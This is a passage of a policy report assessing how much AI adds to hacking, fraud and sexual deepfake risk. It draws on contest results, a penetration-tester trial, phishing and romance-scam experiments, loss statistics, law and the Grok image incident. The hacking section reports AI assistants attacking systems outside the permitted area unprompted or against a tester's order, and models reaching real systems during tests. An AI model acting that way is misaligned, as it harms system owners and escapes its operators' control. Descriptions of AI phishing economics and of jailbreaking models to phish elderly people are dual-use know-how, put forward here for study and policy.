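| Pogorelec | teams with and without AI at a November 2025 contest | each other, on the same 36 challenges | teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate, or 1.69 times among the top 5% |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 of 95 contestants, mostly undergraduates, over 24 hours | 12 AI systems working alone; all 41 people also had an AI assistant | the best AI system came second overall, at a cost of $96 |
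| Xi and colleagues | student teams of up to three in three regions | degrees of AI autonomy; every team used AI | more autonomous systems solved more of the challenges that required repeated testing |
| Schachner and Wachter | one student, a co-author, with no hacking experience | 29 people who had tried the same challenges earlier | AI made it easier to get started; no significance tests |

Only the Hack The Box contest compared people with AI to people without it, and its teams were not randomly assigned, so the teams with AI may simply have been better organised. At the company's 2026 event, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, but the company does not claim that the agents were the reason for their ranking. The smaller advantage among the best teams fits the usual finding that AI helps weaker performers most. In November 2025, the only team to finish all 36 challenges was all-human,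 and the best team with AI finished 32.

Tang and colleagues found that people often limited the AI's performance. Many contestants wrote vague requests or handed over whole tasks without the details the assistant needed. The systems that worked alone avoided this by directing themselves. Contestants expected less of AI after the contest than before it. But a few people with little or no hacking knowledge used the assistant as a tutor and solved challenges they could not have solved otherwise.

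Contest results are only a rough guide to performance in real break-ins, because a contest puzzle has a known answer, whereas an attacker has to decide where to look and when to give up.

### A trial with penetration testers

The best human evidence so far comes from penetration testers, who, with permission, attack a client's network to find its weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 of them in China and paired them by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use an AI coding assistant running a DeepSeek model, and the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours, the same kind of testing machine and an identical copy of a practice network. The researchers recorded the screens, which makes secret use of AI unlikely.

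People with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, against 5.6 for those without it, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 people broke into the outer part of the network. The most important difference was that 13 of the 20 people with AI reached the internal part, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The risk ratio is 4.3, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 13 by a rough calculation from the counts that ignores the pairing.

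This result is much clearer than anything the Active Site trial found in biology, even though that trial had almost four times as many participants. Success was common enough to measure, and an AI assistant can do much of a hacking task itself, whereas a chatbot cannot do physical lab work. The comparison is also fair for policy because the control group had ordinary testing software. However, its members had to work without AI tools they probably use every day. In a separate survey of 167 people with testing experience, 95% had used AI for this work in the past year. As in METR's studies of programmers, some of the gap may come from people being out of practice without AI.

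The trial covered one network, one model and one working day. It shows that AI helped people who already had relevant skills, but it included no novices. The highest individual score was 158 points without AI and 135 with it.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same model alone, once, on the same network. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average person in either group, but never reached the internal part of the network. People working with it often did, partly because they told it to abandon a line of attack that wasn't working. But in the university contest, AI alone beat most people who had its help. People using a model can therefore do better or worse than the model does alone. The human contribution may shrink as models improve. The two OpenAI models needed no such help on AISI's range a month later.

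### Removing attack material from training

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on filters, but it can remove cyberattack material from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

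How effective the removal looks depends on the baseline. The released model fails 19% of tasks, twice as many as the version trained on everything, which fails 9.5%. It gained 48 points over its predecessor instead of 57.5, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks models increasingly acquire hacking skill as a by-product of getting better at programming and at working independently. That helps explain why so much ability remained, since Moonshot could not remove those skills without ruining the product.

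Removing the data seems to have made the model little worse for ordinary users. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it led all open-weight models on a general index of ability in early December. However, defenders lost some of the same help as attackers, and because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, other people can train the missing skills back in. Data removal can therefore delay the spread of an ability but not prevent it. The delay has some value, given that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in AISI's cyber tests by six to ten months in 2025 and by less in later tests.

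### What incidents show

In late November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used AI systems built by security professionals for legitimate testing. The agency added that none of the targeted weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

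The agency's last remark is about what attackers can do, not how often they can do it, so it doesn't settle the matter even for someone who wants AI-specific rules only where AI adds something. The agency also said that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and cutting their costs. If an attack that once took a week now takes an afternoon, a criminal can attempt many more, and expected harm rises even if no attacker gains a new ability.

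The agency's own statements show how recent the change is. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of software patches, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though officials had still not seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, officials reported the increase in AI-assisted attacks. A count of such attacks can rise because AI caused more attacks, because existing attackers switched to AI, or because investigators got better at recognising its use. Only extra attacks or extra damage caused by AI count as marginal risk.

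The argument over the Binance theft involves the same difficulty. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool, which made it easy to call this an AI attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal objects that the tool belonged to Binance. Segal argues that it was the only new element and that the rest of the attack needed no AI.

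To show that AI mattered, an investigator would have to identify a step that the thieves could not have taken without it, or that would have taken them so long that Binance would have noticed. Hijacking the tool may have been such a step, but they might have hijacked a staff account instead. The FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so the group could evidently already carry out very large thefts. The larger sum stolen in 2026 does not show that AI helped, because the size of a theft depends mostly on how much the victim holds.

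If Segal is right, the case provides little evidence about how much AI adds to a hacker's skill. It instead supports a rule requiring companies to limit what their own AI tools can access, because filters on the thieves' chatbot would not have protected Binance from its own software.

### What defenders gain

Any estimate of marginal risk has to account for defenders' large gains in 2026. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that Linux maintainers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Anthropic's programme that the best models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. In Yu and colleagues' trial, AI almost tripled the number of valid findings and raised the researchers' payments to participants by only about 5%.

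More findings also mean more checking. Experts in that trial reviewed 411 claimed findings from the group with AI and rejected a quarter of them. They reviewed 139 from the other group and rejected about a fifth. A software maker that receives three times as many reports needs more people to sort them, although Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models.

A flaw also remains dangerous until users install the repair, which a hospital with old equipment may take months to do, or never do. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-assisted attacks will probably grow while automated defences catch up. That seems right for the near term, because a company's staff have to worry about an AI system crashing their computers and an attacker does not.

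Chismon's argument contradicts Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would stay ahead in access to AI and its use. Project Glasswing was an attempt to make that assumption true by giving defenders the best model first. The head start was short, since GPT-5.5 had comparable scores within weeks. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe, which is mild evidence that defences held or that attackers were slow to change their habits.

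### Computer misuse law and AI-specific measures

Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes intentional access without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 does much the same. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its member countries to outlaw similar conduct. Attempts are also crimes, as is some conduct before an attack. For example, it has been an offence in Britain since 2008 to supply a tool believing that it is likely to be used in hacking.

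Guidance on that offence tells British prosecutors to consider whether somebody made the tool primarily for crime and whether it has a legitimate market. Testing kits have remained available on that basis, and general AI models would too, although the offence, read literally, might cover a company whose model has a hundred million users, some of whom are certainly criminals. The American act lets victims sue intruders but expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. A company that loses money to an AI-assisted attack therefore cannot use the act to sue a developer who was careless about safeguards, and would have to rely on general tort law.

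Two further limits matter more in practice. Many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them, as the Binance case shows. Hacking offences also require a person to know that the access is unauthorised. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, which their developers had not intended. In the trial of penetration testers, 15 of the 20 people with AI made at least one attempt on a system outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of 20 without it. In some cases the AI did this without being told to, or after the tester had forbidden it. A careless tester or developer may then have committed no crime, although the system's owner has suffered the same intrusion.

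So far, the measures that respond most directly to the evidence are voluntary ones taken by developers. OpenAI says its "Critical" threshold applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The threshold tests ability without comparing it to a baseline, which suits a case where AI replaces the attacker. AISI says its range result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview.

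Governments have mostly responded with tests and advice. The NCSC responded to the range result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Firms should follow this advice whether or not AI is behind the next attack. Others have asked governments to do more. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US policy institute IAPS, called on policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk that requires urgent action, and Amodei's plan includes mandatory testing for cyber risks.

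No law is yet based on the December result, which is only days old. California's SB 53 came earlier, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, as AISI's models did on the range. The definition lists expert help with biological weapons but not help to a human hacker. If the trial of penetration testers is a good guide, a model working with a skilled person could do damage that it could not do alone, and a developer could leave that risk out of its catastrophic risk assessment under the statute.

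## Fraud: experiments on targets and statistics of losses

Fraud works only if somebody believes it, so researchers can study the target instead of the attacker. They send people a harmless imitation of a scam and count how many click a link, trust the sender or do what the sender asks. The baseline is usually a message written by a person, because criminals have always been able to write their own or pay someone to. These experiments don't measure financial losses, because taking participants' savings would be unethical. But fraud is common enough that governments and banks publish yearly losses.

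### Phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, has led three experiments on phishing emails written by AI. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 112 people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on 101 people recruited around universities. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. A separate and much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), was part of the security training at a German university with 7,741 staff.

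The table gives the share of people who clicked the link.

| Experiment | Ordinary phishing email | Email by a human expert | Email by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | not tested | not tested | 11% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 4.1% | 24.2% | 3.7% generic, 10.0% personalised |

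The results in the first two rows are dated, because the models are from 2023 and 2024. The models in the second experiment were about two years old when Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published it in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

Those rows are weak evidence that AI caught up with human experts within a year. Each group in the 2024 experiment had about 25 people, so the AI emails could really have been up to about 28 percentage points better or worse than the experts'. The experiment also compared AI emails tailored to each person with a single email that the human experts wrote for their whole group.

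Czybik and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which a senior security researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same public information as the AI. The researcher's emails got 2.4 times the AI's click rate. The AI emails came from fairly small open-weight models, so better models might have narrowed the gap. The university had also told staff to expect phishing tests, which probably lowered all the click rates.

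Emails personalised by AI reportedly had nearly three times the click rate of generic emails. This overstates the effect of personalisation, because most people who received a generic email had no public information online and were less likely to click. Among people with such information, a rough calculation from the subgroup figures gives click rates of about 5% for generic emails written by a person and 7% for those written by AI. On that comparison, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of one and a half to two.

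The test with older people had no human-written emails, so it cannot show uplift. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails, and 12 people clicked. Four of the nine different messages drew no clicks, according to an account in Carrier Management (2025). A click rate from one or two messages may therefore depend more on the message than on who or what wrote it.

### Romance scams and cloned voices

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal spends weeks befriending or courting someone by text, then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the friendship stage. For seven days, 22 people chatted with two partners they believed to be human. One was a university staff member and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install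 a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human 18%, and participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy.

The gap in compliance is about six people. Because the same participants answered both requests, an exact test would find the gap significant only if nobody agreed to the human's request and refused the AI's. The two partners also recommended different apps, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scam workers have months of practice and often work under threat. The result is good evidence that an AI agent can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional.

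Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them trafficked into the work. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT, chiefly for translation, polishing text and drafting replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI. Changes in AI prices may since have reversed that, but whether AI is cheap depends on whose labour it replaces. Translation is a clearer gain, because it lets the same workers reach victims in languages they don't speak.

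Two studies of cloned voices published in journals in 2025 used voice-cloning tools from 2024, so their results are dated too. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) played short recordings to 604 people. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate test, listeners identified 61% of clones as AI and 67% of real voices as real, where guessing would give 50%.

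Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments with 50 listeners each. In one, listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human. In another, which also included AI voices that did not copy anyone, the figures were 70% and 72%. Clones and real voices may have been hard to tell apart partly because the researchers removed breaths and hesitations from the real recordings.

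Neither study asked listeners to do anything, so neither measures how many people would send money. Scammers were phoning grandparents and pretending to be a grandchild in trouble long before voice cloning, often without trying to copy the voice. To measure what cloning adds, a study would have to compare that call with the same call in a cloned voice, and neither did. The listeners also did not know the speakers personally. A parent might notice a flaw that a stranger would miss, or might be too frightened to listen for one.

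### How equal persuasion can mean more harm

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write one tailored email by hand, while their AI tool did it for about four cents. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, AI emails cost less than three cents each, or about 30 cents per click, while emails written by hand took half an hour of a specialist's time per click.

The 2024 paper uses these costs to estimate profits. It assumes that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks end in payment, a rate borrowed from legitimate marketing. An email is then worth about $1.70 to the criminal, whether an expert or an AI wrote it. An expert who sends two emails an hour makes about $3.50, while someone who spends one minute on each AI email sends 60 and makes about $100. The paper concludes that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences.

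Their calculation is unfair to the human expert, though, because it allows half an hour per recipient, while in the experiment one expert email went to the whole group. If half an hour's work reaches 25 people, the expert makes nearly $90 an hour on the same assumptions. The researchers point out that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, so the advantage of AI grows with the number of targets. They estimate that an AI tool would cost about $16,000 to develop and would break even at between 2,900 and 54,000 targets, depending on how many clicks lead to payment.

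Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, so AI can add risk by raising any of the three. Suppose a swindler writes 20 tailored messages a day, 1% of recipients pay, and each loses $500. The expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × $500 = $100 a day. If an AI system that is exactly as persuasive sends 2,000 messages a day, the expected harm is $10,000 a day. An experiment on recipients would find a risk ratio of 1 and no uplift, yet the marginal risk is $9,900 a day. Even if the AI were only two fifths as persuasive, roughly the ratio of clicks that Czybik and colleagues found, the expected harm would be $4,000 a day.

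In that example, the swindler would otherwise write by hand, but most phishing is already mass mail, which costs almost nothing to send. If the swindler would otherwise have sent one generic message to the same 2,000 people, and 0.5% of them had paid, the harm without AI would have been $5,000 a day. AI would then add $5,000 a day by making the same number of messages more convincing. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, an essay about the earlier experiment with 112 people, similarly says that tailored phishing now costs as little as mass mailing.

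Even when scam messages take little effort to write, other factors limit the harm. To steal $10,000 a day in $500 payments, a swindler has to collect 20 of them. If he can move only three a day without detection, the harm is limited to $1,500 a day. In the scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, senior staff handled the final stage, when victims hand over large sums, because insiders considered it too important to automate. People who receive many convincing messages may also learn to distrust them.

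### Filters and bank checks

Spam filters stop a good deal of ordinary fraud. When Heiding and colleagues wanted a typical scam email for their control group in 2024, email programs blocked the real ones, and the researchers had to tone the message down until it got through. Filters are less effective against messages that look like ordinary correspondence. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their emails from filtering during the experiment, but they also tested 3,949 of them against its commercial filter, which flagged one. They say filters can do much better once an attack shows a pattern, such as repeated sender names.

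AI can also help detect phishing. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which few people would accept in an email filter.

Banks can intervene later, and their checks work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. One of the older people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. According to UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, its members prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about two thirds of what criminals attempted. Banks find it harder to stop payments that customers make willingly, as in romance-baiting. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of such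 payments, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to question a suspicious transfer.

### What the loss statistics count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PPC Land reports that losses rose by 26% to $20.9 billion. The total includes only losses that victims reported, so it depends on how many people know about the centre and are willing to admit they were cheated.

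That year the FBI counted AI separately for the first time. It received 22,364 complaints that "contained references to" AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. These complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. In investment scams, the largest category, they accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

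The FBI says the AI figures may be too low, and most victims have no way of knowing whether a chatbot wrote the messages they received. The figures could also be too high, since a complaint might mention AI only because the swindler was selling shares in a nonexistent AI company. Even a perfect count would not show how much AI added, because a fraud that used AI might have succeeded without it.

Total losses don't show how much AI adds to fraud either. Losses reported to the FBI nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022, from $3.5 billion to $10.3 billion, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. The 26% rise in 2025 was slower than the rises in 2021 and 2022. If all the losses recorded as involving AI were additional, they would explain about a fifth of the 2025 increase. AI that victims did not recognise could explain more of it, but so could cryptocurrency, which makes money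 easier to move and harder to recover.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports and classifies them by type of scam and method of contact. Reported losses rose by 25% to $12.5 billion in 2024, while the number of reports barely changed. The share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scams may have become more convincing, or people may have become less likely to report failed attempts.

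Unlike American losses, British losses held steady. UK Finance put the total at £1.17 billion in 2024, about the same as in 2023, although British criminals had the same chatbots. UK Finance counts cases that banks have confirmed, so the two countries' totals are not directly comparable. Still, the flat British total suggests that widely available AI does not by itself make losses rise rapidly where banks check payments closely.

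### Fraud offences, the robocall ruling and the new bills

The main fraud offences apply whatever tool the offender uses. The US wire fraud statute of 1952 covers any scheme to cheat people of money that uses electronic communication between states or countries, and carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. Under Britain's Fraud Act of 2006, someone who dishonestly makes a false statement, intending to gain by it, commits the offence even if nobody believes it. The Act also makes it an offence to supply an article knowing that it is designed for fraud. This would cover the seller of a chatbot built for scams, but not the developer of a general model.

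Regulators have also adapted older rules. After the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 to AI-generated voices. The Act bans most calls in "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called, and the FCC's ruling of February 2024 relied on that phrase. Recipients can sue for at least $500 per call, and state attorneys general can sue too. But the ruling does little to stop a criminal who already ignores the law. The consultant was fined for faking the caller ID, which would have been illegal with a human mimic as well. Barrington and colleagues note that the phone company that transmitted the calls was fined $1 million, and a company with a licence and an address is much easier to deter than such a criminal.

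The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids impersonating a government body or a business by any method. It lets the agency seek refunds for victims and penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. As adopted, the rule did not cover impersonation of a private individual, such as a grandchild. In February 2024, the FTC had proposed extending it to people who impersonate individuals and to companies that supply the means of impersonation when they know, or have reason to know, of the fraud.

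Members of Congress have proposed AI-specific laws on top of these. Supporters argue that traditional fraud laws no longer match the speed and reach of AI scams, according to Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud*. When an offender used AI, the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) would raise maximum fines for existing offences to between $1 million and $2 million and set maximum sentences of 20 to 30 years, according to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025). But wire fraud already carries up to 20 years and bank fraud up to 30, so the bill would mainly increase fines.

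Longer sentences also do little when the police rarely catch anyone. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams are ever caught. At that rate, a 20-year sentence means an expected punishment of under four days, and a 30-year sentence under five and a half. Since a victim's loss does not depend on the tool, the bill's heavier penalty also has to be justified on other grounds. One possible reason is that AI lets an offender reach more people, but American judges can already give longer sentences for larger losses and more victims.

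The *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, which two senators introduced in March, would make it an offence to use realistic audio or visual impersonations to obtain money or other valuables. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill gives a maximum sentence of three years, far less than for wire fraud. According to the Office of Rep. Buchanan, the prohibition extends to "technologically manipulated" material, which makes it less AI-specific than the bill's title suggests. It applies only to fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing, so it might not cover a crude clone that fooled a frightened grandparent. It would also not cover the written messages in the phishing and romance experiments. The bill's most useful provision is probably the one that lets the FTC bring civil cases over impersonation of individuals, which the 2024 rule does not cover.

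The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025), introduced in the Senate in December, also deals with the 1991 robocall law. Heiding and Lermen recommend making AI companies monitor their models for fraud and pay for losses that result from inadequate safeguards, but none of the three bills would do this. Such a duty would be hard to apply to messages that look innocent. Popular safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through them. Czybik and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own machines, where no developer could have monitored them.

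## Non-consensual intimate imagery: counts, surveys and gaps in the law

Researchers could test scam emails on people because imitations do little damage. They cannot run a similar trial on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because making a sexual image of a real person without consent is itself the abuse.

A trial would also be of little use to legislators. Almost anyone with a suitable tool succeeds in making these images, so AI adds risk mainly by making more people willing to try. As with fraud, a risk ratio does not count those extra attempts.

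The evidence consists of counts of images and of the services that make them, surveys of victims, reports to police and hotlines, and comparisons of the skill and time that different tools require. None of these includes a control group without AI. Most measure absolute risk, so marginal risk has to be inferred.

### The baseline and the 2024 verdict

Before open-weight image models appeared, people had long used photo-editing software to make fake sexual images, as Kapoor and colleagues describe. Face-swapping programs then became popular, and by 2020 a bot on a messaging service had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Only the manual editing was strictly free of AI, because the bot and many of the face-swapping programs used early machine learning. A comparison with the tools of 2021, like the one OpenAI made for weapons, would count all of these methods as existing technology.

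In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open-weight models for non-consensual intimate imagery as considerable. They reasoned that people can adapt such a model to depict a particular person, and that once the adapted model is shared, beginners can use it far more easily than photo-editing software. A company that runs an image model on its own servers can enforce limits on it, but users of an open-weight model can easily remove such limits. Newspapers had also reported several cases with identifiable victims.

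The first two reasons are weaker when the comparison is with the newer existing tools, because face swapping could already depict particular people and people with no editing skill could already use the bot. The argument about control is stronger, because a bot's operator can shut it down, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that technical safeguards in future models would help, because existing models run on ordinary personal devices and would remain in use. They did not quantify "considerable" or cite any study that timed people with and without AI.

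### Models adapted to depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) searched two public repositories and found almost 35,000 adapted models that imitate an identifiable person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these models, 96% depicted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 models tagged as depicting a real person, about 15% of the models it collected.

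The two totals cannot simply be added, because both studies drew heavily on the same repository. Both also relied on names, tags and other descriptions, so they miss models that people share privately or label misleadingly. Downloads don't measure how many images people make, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures with it. Not every model of a real person is used to make sexual images, although Hawkins found that many of the descriptions signalled that purpose. The repository prohibited users from publicly sharing explicit content about real people but could not control what they did after downloading a model.

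These counts support the 2024 claim that adapted models would spread. They also bear on Kapoor and colleagues' view that cracking down on the distribution of models tailored to NCII was feasible. In May 2025 the main repository banned models of real people after payment companies pressured it. The ban probably made the models harder to find, but it did not remove the copies people already had.

### Surveys, police and hotlines

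Surveys can reach victims who never appear in a count of images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and over one in five reported at least one form of this abuse, which includes taking, creating, sharing or threatening to share intimate images. In a separate 2024 analysis by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of abuse involving synthetic images. Abuse with real photographs was evidently still much more common at the time.

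Rates for teenagers look higher. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. About 6% said somebody had made a fake nude image of them, and 13% knew someone it had happened to. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so age may not explain all of the gap between 2.2% and 6%.

Surveys miss people who do not know that an image of them exists. Victims are more likely to be unaware of synthetic images because they need never have posed for one. Results also depend heavily on wording and sampling. Earlier studies of a related abuse, taking intimate photographs without consent, found rates from 10.7% to 33.2%, according to *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*. All these surveys predate the image tools of 2026.

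Police figures depend on who comes forward. In South Korea, police recorded 180 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2023 and about 1,200 in 2024. A national outcry in August 2024 led to a police crackdown, so some of the increase reflects victims who would not have reported a year earlier. In the ten-country survey, nearly a third of victims had told nobody.

The longest series of counts for sexual imagery of children comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds such material and has it removed. In 2023 its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single forum in one month. They assessed 11,108 of these and judged 2,562 realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. In 2025 the foundation recorded 3,440 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. Its totals include only what its analysts find or other people report, so they rise when analysts search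 more. But more searching is unlikely to explain a more than 250-fold increase in a year, and video models had improved greatly. AI material was still a small part of the foundation's work in 2025, when it confirmed more than 300,000 reports of all kinds.

### Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok for an image in a public post, and it publishes the result in the same conversation. In late December 2025, X users began asking it in large numbers to sexualise photographs of women and children. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared an image of himself that Grok had altered. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days,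 up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

| Count | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | AI models classified 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection | at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification of a random sample of 20,000 images | about 3 million sexualised images of adults and children (65%) |
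| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | a model flagged conversations, and a person checked every one it flagged | 1,526 of 50,041 image conversations (3.05%) |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised, and from these estimated a total of about 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also found 101 images that appeared to show children, and from these estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that total a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen it.

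Neither January count established whether the people pictured had consented. A news agency report in Space Daily notes that the center did not say how many of the images were made without consent. Some users altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did. Both counts also omit what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

The smaller estimates from the time show how much the method matters. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December in the stream of images it observed. Indicator also gives the researcher Genevieve Oh's figure of 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, or about five a minute, whereas Bloomberg reported 6,700 an hour, or about 112 a minute. The hourly figure is probably right, since the center's total works out at 190 a minute.

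*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) used a narrower measure after X had tightened its rules. On 8 January X limited image requests to paying users, and the following week it said it would no longer let people obtain such pictures of real people through Grok's public account. The researchers collected about two million public conversations, in 50,041 of which Grok had made an image they could still retrieve. They counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The 1,526 cases make up 3.05% of those 50,041 conversations, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

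Even this careful count is probably too low. Another 1,436 images had disappeared before the researchers could examine them, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of them were abusive, the share would be just under 6%. The checks were also better at catching false alarms than missed cases. The researchers tested their model on 200 conversations, 100 that it had flagged and 100 that it had not, and judging by the published scores, it probably missed about one case. If that case was among the 100 unflagged conversations, the same rate across the other 47,000 or so would add about 470 cases and bring the share to 4%.

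The fall from 41% or 65% to 3% therefore reflects both a real change and a much stricter definition. The restrictions must account for some of the fall, but nobody has measured how much by applying one definition to both periods. In the later study, nine users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. Private individuals made up 23%, but this figure is unreliable because the model identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

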